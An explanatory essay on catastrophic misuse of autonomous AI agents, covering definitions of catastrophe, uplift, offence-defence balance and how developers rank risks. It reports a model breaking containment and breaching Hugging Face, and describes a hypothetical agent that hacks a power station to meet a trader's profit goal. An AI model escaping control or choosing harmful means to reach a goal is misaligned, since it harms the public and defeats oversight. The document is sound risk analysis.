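# Catastrophic misuse of autonomous AI, and how it is weighed against the benefits for knowledge work

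## What counts as catastrophic misuse of an autonomous AI system?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm very large numbers of people. The usual examples are a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on a power grid or payment system, and automated weapons or surveillance used against a population. The subject has become pressing because companies now sell AI systems that do long tasks on their own, and the skills that make those systems worth paying for are largely the skills an attacker needs. Legislators, developers and researchers set different thresholds for "catastrophic" risk, ranging from a few dozen casualties to several million deaths.

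### AI agents and the work they do

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an environment for running code, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce. Most of what people ask agents to do is knowledge work, meaning work whose product is information or judgement, such as programming, research, law, medicine and analysis.

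At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams.

A hospital's IT manager might ask an agent to spend a weekend going through the appointment system's code, finding the security flaws, confirming that each is real and writing the repairs. An extortionist who wants to lock hospitals out of their own records needs the same work, except for the repairs, done on someone else's system without permission. The two jobs differ mainly in who owns the system and what the user intends, and an agent often has only the user's word for either.

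Autonomous AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, biological ability can unlock "discoveries and cures" but can also lower the barriers to making weapons, and cyber ability helps protect vulnerable systems but also creates a risk of attacks at scale.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

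Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. In a malfunction the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way, which covers everything from an invented fact in a medical answer to an agent that nobody can bring back under control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society and the economy, with no culprit and no fault to repair; their examples include disruption to the labour market and the weakening of people's critical thinking. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so a weapon built with a model's help is misuse in one vocabulary and a systemic risk in the other.)

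The distinction between intentional and unintentional harm matters because the remedies differ. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists customer identity checks, detection of malicious use and stronger security around the model as measures against intentional harm, and failure analysis and better accountability as measures against unintentional harm. Making an agent more reliable reduces malfunctions but does not reduce misuse, and it may make the agent more useful to someone who intends harm.

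Agents are hard to fit into this scheme because a person can state a goal and let the agent choose the means. Suppose an electricity trader holds contracts that pay out if prices rise, and tells an agent to make the position profitable by Friday. The agent breaks into a poorly protected scheduling system at a power station and takes the station offline during a cold spell. Prices rise, and people die in unheated homes. The typed instruction doesn't settle whether this is misuse, which depends on what the trader knew and intended. If the trader never imagined such a thing, it is a malfunction. If the trader hoped for something like this and kept the instruction vague to be able to deny it later, it is misuse. If the trader saw in the agent's log that it was probing a power station and let it run anyway, the case falls somewhere between the two.

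Agents have exceeded their bounds in practice. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentions a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Researchers who classify AI risks have met the same difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They listed people using AI as a weapon separately from dangerous capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, but they concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Chin prefers to describe each risk along several dimensions, including intent and who acts (a human, an AI or some combination). Under this approach, it is clear who acted in the trader's case, and only the trader's intent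 remains to be established.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers certain conduct by a model regardless of what the user intended. It applies when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

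### What autonomy changes for a misuser

Large attacks have usually needed several people with uncommon skills, and the organiser has had to find, persuade, pay and trust each of them. An AI agent can replace some of these accomplices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the policy's more serious level of chemical and biological ability if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number (Anthropic suggests hundreds) of world-leading specialists.

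Autonomy also increases the number of attacks a misuser can carry out. A skilled intruder can attend to a few targets at a time, but software that does the same work can run continuously in as many copies as the misuser can pay for. OpenAI is concerned that a model which removes the bottlenecks on cyber operations could upset the balance between attack and defence just by multiplying familiar kinds of attack. Continuous operation also leaves other people less time to notice an attack. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent's autonomy makes it harder for humans to step in before a malfunction causes harm, and the same is true of deliberate misuse.

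When an attacker has no accomplices, the public loses an unplanned protection, because recruits may refuse, lose their nerve or go to the police. If each of ten conspirators had an independent one-in-ten chance of informing, the plot would stay secret about 35% of the time, compared with 81% for two conspirators. These numbers are invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but it is hard to dispute that a plot involving fewer people is more likely to stay secret.

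Human recruits may refuse to help with an attack, and whether a misuser faces a similar obstacle with an AI model depends on how they access it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to decline such work, screen requests and close the account, so an attempt there might meet more scrutiny than a human gang would. Bengio and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can more easily remove the safeguards and work unmonitored. They are also unsure how much material obstacles still hold back someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon, and an agent that works only through a computer does not supply the materials.

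In April 2025, OpenAI still treated long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, as a subject for further research. It most closely tracked AI's biological and chemical capabilities, its cybersecurity capabilities, and its ability to improve itself.

### Threat models and uplift

Analysts make a claim like "AI could help terrorists" testable by turning it into a threat model, which describes a specific route to harm, including who acts, what they want, what stops them now and what AI would change. For the hospital extortionist, the actor is a small criminal group that wants ransom. The group is held back by a shortage of skilled intruders, and an AI agent would let it attack hundreds of hospitals at once. People who know hospitals or criminal groups can check each of these claims. Chin objects to using "threat model" for every AI risk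 because the term implies a threat actor, which misuse always has but some other risks don't.

The last item in a threat model, what AI would change, is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. In an uplift study, researchers give the model to some participants and a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, to others, then compare the results. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 25 of 100 complete it with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. If the comparison group had used last year's model instead and 20 of them had succeeded, the uplift would be 5 points.

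What counts as catastrophic misuse depends in large part on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons level, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An old baseline counts everything AI has added since, while one that moves forward with each release could make every new model look nearly harmless even as the total added by AI kept growing. SB 53 sets its own baseline by disregarding information that a model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model.

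### How large is "catastrophic"?

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Source | Term | People | Money | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in the text from AGORA | Catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | None |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None |
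| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", as examples |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in losses | Civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as global democratic collapse |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths, as an example | No number | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |

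California's figure is the lowest by a wide margin, and legislators chose to lower it while drafting the bill. The version that a California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people, but by the Assembly's September analysis the number was 50. The law also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits one of the unsupervised acts described above, or evades the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating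 the Frontier* (2026).

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its safety work also covers many smaller harms. The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used nearly the same numbers, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current version uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Yet in its June proposal for government rules, Anthropic (2026) recommended a legal definition in line with SB 53. The two positions are compatible, since a court needs a threshold it can apply and a company may want its own policy to focus on the very worst outcomes. But the plain meaning makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the policy covers a given danger. Anthropic offers a comparison only for novel chemical and biological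 weapons, where it refers to events as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

An event can easily count as catastrophic under one definition and not another. Suppose a criminal sets an agent loose on a payment company, and the agent, unsupervised, destroys records worth 3 billion dollars without hurting anyone. SB 53 covers that risk, because the law counts intangible property and the act is a cyberattack without human oversight. The loss is far below OpenAI's threshold, and on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used it is "severe", one step short of catastrophic. If the criminal instead approved every step, the damage would be the same, but the event would probably fall outside California's definition too, since a cyberattack qualifies only if meaningful human oversight is missing. The law's wording also leaves unclear whether many small attacks count as a single incident, for example if 10,000 copies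 of an agent each steal 200,000 dollars from a different firm, for a total of 2 billion.

The definitions also weigh deaths against money differently. SB 53 equates 50 casualties with a billion dollars, or 20 million dollars per person. The expert survey equates a million deaths with 100 billion dollars, or 100,000 dollars per death, so an economic disaster reaches the top of its scale far more easily than a lethal one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. Their panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 above 10%, but some of those experts may have been thinking of a breakdown that costs 100 billion dollars and kills few people.

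## Do the risks of advanced AI grow with its rewards?

Many people who write about catastrophic misuse believe that AI agents become more dangerous as they become more useful. If so, nobody can have the full benefits of advanced AI without accepting a larger chance of disaster. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of an agent's value for knowledge work comes from general abilities: expertise in many fields, planning, persistence over long projects and cheap copying.
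2. A project to kill large numbers of people or wreck critical systems needs the same abilities.
3. An agent that has these abilities can apply them to any project, whatever the user intends.
4. Therefore, an agent that is more useful for knowledge work also makes greater harm possible.

The conclusion is only about what is possible. The actual risk also depends on how many people want to do such harm and how well everyone else can defend against them.

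### Skill and motive

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described the rewards of "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology come at least ten times faster. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

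*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is Amodei's companion essay on the dangers. He imagines that anyone can rent an AI genius that does as it is told. Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and he argues that few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. There have been exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Powerful AI would give the loner a virologist's ability without the training and career that make most virologists unlikely to misuse it.

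One difficulty is that many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that we should expect this if successful attacks currently require a lot of ability, because people who lack it never appear in the record. He points out that crimes that need little skill, like school shootings, attract a different kind of person.

The argument works even if Amodei is wrong about the correlation between skill and motive. Imagine a country of 100 million adults, where 10,000 have the skill to make a certain weapon and 100 would like to use one. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. Suppose an AI model then gives the skill to all 10 million people with a science degree. The expected number rises to 10, a thousandfold increase that matches the increase in skilled people. If skilled people are currently less likely than others to have the motive,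 the starting number is lower and the increase is larger.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people who want to carry out such an attack may not actually do it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, can't easily target particular people, and could take months of patient work even with an AI model's help. He answers that some terrorists are very patient, like the hijackers of September 11, 2001, and that one person with the motive is enough, however rare it is. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people. He also notes that the risk is harder to predict because mass murderers tend to copy each other's methods, so biological attacks could stay rare for decades or spread after the first one.

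Quartz described Amodei's essay as partly a positioning statement by someone helping to lead the gold rush he warns about. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his factual claims against outside evidence, but it doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises.

### Same source, different rates

"Risk grows with reward" can mean that risk and reward have the same source, that they grow at the same rate, or that developers can't separate them. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

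The risks and rewards of advanced AI seem to come largely from the same capabilities. Amodei's main worry about biology is that a model could act like technical support, guiding a person of average ability through a long process and helping whenever something goes wrong. The same help would be useful to a graduate student whose experiment keeps failing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A hospital that wants its software repaired would pay for the same skill in computer security. The overlap isn't complete, since an agent's knowledge of tax law is valuable to an accountant but wouldn't help someone make a poison.

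But a shared source doesn't mean that risk and reward grow at the same rate. Amodei gives the reason in his earlier essay, where he asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Similarly, greater intelligence may add little to a project that is waiting on slow experiments, missing data or other people's permission. Each project has its own bottlenecks, and these are removed at different times.

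Partial success is also worth more in knowledge work than in a complex attack. An agent that can do 60% of a firm's tasks is valuable because each finished task is worth something by itself, whereas an attack with several steps fails if any step fails. Suppose a harmful project has four steps. Three are desk work, and a novice using a model succeeds at each as often as that model succeeds at ordinary tasks. The fourth is a hands-on step that the first four models barely help with. The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently.

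| Model | Ordinary tasks done well | Each desk-based step | Hands-on step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fifth | 90% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

The benefit rises by the same ten points from each model to the next. The chance of harm stays below 1% for the first four models, then increases about seventyfold with the fifth. Someone who looked only at the first four might conclude that the danger was small and growing slowly, and be shocked by the fifth. The hands-on step is the one to test, since a high score on the other three steps is weak evidence of whether the project would work.

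The jump could also come much later, or never. If no model ever helps with the hands-on step, the chance of success can't exceed 1%, however useful the models become.

Bottlenecks also slow the benefits. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. Terrorists don't need approval, so in biology the harm could arrive before many of the cures. But they have to work in secret and, unlike a drug company, can't openly hire staff, buy equipment or ask colleagues for advice.

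### Materials and hands-on skill

Sceptics often say that biological weapons will remain hard to make, because an AI model can't hand anyone a pathogen and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. The standard example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, a strong motive and a senior member trained in virology. It tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but Amodei acknowledges that it lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The cult killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in 1995, far fewer than would die in the kind of catastrophe he fears.

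Amodei thinks that both barriers are weaker now. *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026)*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, agrees that expertise, tacit knowledge and practical difficulties used to hold back the worst biological misuse, and adds that a capable model could reduce those difficulties by coaching someone through them. Experiments are needed to find out whether coaching can replace practice. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The resulting likelihood depends as much on the starting probability as on the multiplier, since a tiny probability is still tiny when doubled.

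The availability of materials depends partly on policy. Some companies make DNA to order, and when Amodei wrote his essay, US federal law didn't require them to check orders for dangerous sequences. He cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A government could make dangerous materials harder to get without regulating AI. Amodei supports mandatory screening in addition to limits on models.

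The need for hands-on laboratory skill may also become less of a barrier as AI improves. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for writing as if progress mostly stops once the "country of geniuses" exists. Mowshowitz expects such a country to quickly make further advances, including in robotics. If robots could do the laboratory work, an attacker might not need that skill. This would take time, and the attacker would still need access to the robots, but today's physical limits are weak evidence about the limits a decade from now.

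### Can developers remove the dangerous abilities?

Most knowledge workers never need to know anything about making weapons. A lawyer, an accountant or a web designer would barely notice if a model knew nothing about dangerous pathogens. If developers could remove the dangerous knowledge, or stop the model from sharing it, the public could keep most of the rewards without most of the risk.

This is a strong objection to the claim that risk and reward are inseparable, and it is strongest in biology. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's output, to block material related to biological weapons. Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. That figure leaves out the burden on researchers whose legitimate questions get blocked, but it suggests that the developer can afford to separate the risk from the reward.

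A classifier doesn't have to catch everything, either. Amodei notes that people sometimes claim to have beaten the classifiers after getting the model to reveal a single fact, such as the genome of a virus. He is worried about detailed help over weeks or months, and an attacker who gets one answer still lacks the rest. Restoring a single bottleneck also reverses the jump in danger that came from losing it. In the invented example above, blocking help with the hands-on step alone would bring the fifth model's 36% back down to 0.7%.

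Separating the risks of AI from its benefits is harder when the danger lies in general skill. A developer might delete facts about pathogens from a model, but an agent with a web browser can read the scientific literature, and a sufficiently capable one might work out the missing facts. Deleting its ability to read papers, plan experiments and diagnose failures would make it much less useful for medicine. In computer security there may be almost nothing to delete, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, so developers have to rely more on judging who the user is and what they want.

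So the third premise of the argument is true of a model with no safeguards, but good safeguards make it less true. How far developers can separate the risks from the rewards depends on the field and on whether the people who control the model want to separate them.

### What happens when defenders have AI too?

The argument so far covers only how better tools help attackers. Defenders can use AI too, and in some fields they might gain more from it than attackers do. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance.

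Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts equally. In one of their models, a piece of software has a fixed number of hidden flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can use an average of A × (N − D)/N flaws.

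If an attacker and a defender each find one of a program's ten flaws, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Equal improvements in finding flaws therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

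In the model, better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort. Giving everyone a moderately good tool could make software less safe, but giving everyone an excellent one could make it safer than it was before. The defender benefits further if AI tools tend to find the same flaws for both sides. In software, then, risk might fall as AI becomes more capable.

However, this good outcome depends on the strong assumptions that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In reality, someone has to write the fix and every user has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lag behind in security. They benefit from what large technology companies spend on protecting their products, but they often run so much software and equipment of their own that they need to invest as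 well. A small hospital could remain exposed long after the major software companies have fixed their products.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less optimistic about what happens as defenders invest more. It examines the ratio between the effect of one more unit of AI for the attacker and the effect of one more unit for the defender. In this model, the attacker's AI helps the attacker directly and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender adds more, so each further unit of defence helps less relative to a further unit of attack. But the ratio only describes a given moment, and the eventual outcome depends on what each side pays and how it responds to the other.

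Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which defenders win in the end, holds when defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. They doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its target nine times out of ten. On average, one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred, so more investment on both sides leads to more destruction.

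They left attacks with pathogens to future work. Covering every point of attack would mean protecting nearly everyone before an outbreak spread, for example with cleaner indoor air or very fast vaccines. Amodei thinks that biology currently favours the attacker because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep up if people invest in it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which also suggests that biology currently gives attackers the advantage, and warn that AI could increase that advantage. Having a better model might not be enough for the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat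 weaker one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) classes both biology and critical infrastructure as fields where attackers have the advantage, since they need only one flaw that the defender overlooked. It recommends spreading dual-use technology widely if it favours defence and restricting it if it favours catastrophic attacks. This is sensible advice when it is clear which side a technology favours, but software may favour attackers this year and defenders in five years. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that working to shift the advantage towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side has it, and is worth doing either way.

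### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even if defence improved in almost every field, civilisation could still be in danger from one where it didn't. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

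Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost nobody wants to destroy one.

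Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in major ways. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. 15% of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, far above the other thresholds for catastrophe discussed so far. He says that in the present world, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

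Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million has apocalyptic motives, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The danger they pose depends on how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years. He estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, since for many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. This makes it less reassuring if only a few people would want to misuse AI.

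An AI system that speeds up research in general would lead to more discoveries sooner, and nobody knows in advance which will be beneficial and which will make a catastrophe possible. Even a thousand beneficial discoveries wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophic one. This is probably the strongest argument for worrying about AI even if most of its uses are good and most attackers fail.

However, the hypothesis doesn't show that a black ball exists. Bostrom calls this an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. Humanity's record is some evidence that black balls are rare, but it is weak evidence about fields we have only begun to explore. The hypothesis also doesn't show that AI would bring a black ball within reach before providing the means to defend against it.

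Bostrom thinks that permanently halting invention would itself be a catastrophe, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This requires telling them apart in advance, and he acknowledges that technologies can be linked, so that developing one leads to others. A more general remedy would be surveillance intense enough to catch anyone preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and says little about the downsides because he considers them well known. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-enabled terrorism could itself lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

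The argument that risk grows with reward therefore shows only that, if defences and safeguards stay the same, a more capable agent lets a malicious user attempt more. It gives no reason to expect a model that is twice as useful to be twice as dangerous. The increase in risk could be close to zero or enormous, and in some fields risk could fall because defences improve. To find out which, we need evidence about particular routes to harm, especially how close current models are to removing the step that has stopped attackers until now.

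## Which misuse scenarios are considered most serious?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give high priority to biological weapons. They disagree about cyberattacks, and one independent ranking puts war first. Much of the disagreement comes from the criteria used, since a scenario may rank high for the number of people it could kill but low for its likelihood or for how much AI would contribute to it.

### How developers choose which risks to prioritise

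Anthropic listed its criteria in an appendix to its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The main one is a combination of high damage and high likelihood. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size, and sometimes reasons about this informally. OpenAI has five tests, which it introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

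| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen? | High likelihood, considered together with damage | Plausible |
| How bad would it be? | High potential damage | Severe |
| What does AI add? | A clear role for AI, beyond other technologies and background conditions | Net new |
| What does history suggest? | Lower priority if such attacks have been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change that | No separate test |
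| Could people respond in time? | Higher priority if early warning is hard to get | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| Can anyone measure it? | No separate test | Measurable |
| Would work on it help with other risks? | Higher priority if so | No separate test |

OpenAI requires a capability to meet every criterion before it goes on the main list, while Anthropic weighs its criteria against each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic could therefore immediately prioritize a danger that nobody knows how to measure, whereas OpenAI leaves even a severe one off its main list until it can be measured, though it can still study it as a research topic.

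Meta's 2025 framework starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and describes scenarios that could lead to them. Meta then assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. A high score on a virology exam therefore matters only if the knowledge it reflects would complete a route to one of those catastrophes.

All of these methods work best for dangers that someone has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable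 condition.

### Why pathogens come before other weapons

Anthropic's first priority among weapons is pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Natural outbreaks show how much damage such pathogens can do. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population.

Even a small increase in the probability of an attack matters when the attack could kill millions of people. If an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people, and AI raised the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be 10,000 additional deaths a year, about 700 times the number Aum Shinrikyo killed in 1995. But the 0.1 figure is made up for illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

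Pathogens also rank high on two of Anthropic's other criteria. A model might supply knowledge and skill that attackers lack, and an attack may come with little warning.

Terrorists have rarely used biological or chemical weapons, and these attacks have caused limited casualties, which is evidence against ranking them among the most serious threats. Under Anthropic's criteria, a threat with this history can still be considered serious if there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic cites a preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks, but acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty in the methods. Someone who thinks models give attackers little practical help could accept all of Anthropic's criteria and still rank biological weapons much lower.

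Chemical weapons rank lower because a single attack is likely to kill fewer people. Anthropic thinks an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic death toll, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This argument is persuasive if the attacks happen one after another. If they all happened on the same day, the first would give no useful warning of the rest, although the preparations would be larger and easier to notice.

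Nuclear weapons could kill as many people as a pandemic, but the main obstacle to making them is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, which a model can't supply. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, also depends on getting the material. Anthropic used to analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, because knowledge can speed up their development much more, but it still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. OpenAI also keeps nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list of risks and treats them as a research topic.

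A developer can give a misuse scenario high priority without thinking the current risk is high. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. It raised its rating for known weapons in August, though not above "low", after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

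### Should cyberattacks be on the list?

Anthropic's February report rates four catastrophic risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that moves dangerously fast. Cyberattacks by people misusing AI aren't among them. OpenAI does track cybersecurity, and in May 2026 it confirmed that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

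Anthropic's report suggests one reason for the omission, which is that robust defences are harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks. Another possible reason is that the two companies have different catastrophes in mind. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes purely economic damage, which a long failure of the payment system might cause without killing many people. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe are more extreme, so fewer cyberattacks would match them.

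In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd "even now" to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models. He understands the argument that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with them. He also worries that a company that picks a few threats to analyse will start to treat them as the only ones that matter.

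Anthropic answers the general worry by arguing that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its effort thinly, and that some of those safeguards will also work against other risks. It also prohibits cyberattacks in its usage policy and has a team that investigates them. But its own proposal for government rules lists offensive cyber operations next to biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to address, which makes it hard to justify leaving them off the company's own core list.

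### What 272 experts thought

Developers have a commercial interest in how they rank risks, so comparing their lists with an outside survey is useful. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some panelists may have worked for AI developers, but the core research team declared no competing interests.

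The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

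Without additional measures, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlaps with those of several other risks, so small differences in the ranking mean little. With pragmatic measures, both averages fell to about 12%. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns, 26.8% of members included weapons and cyberattacks, more than included any other risk.

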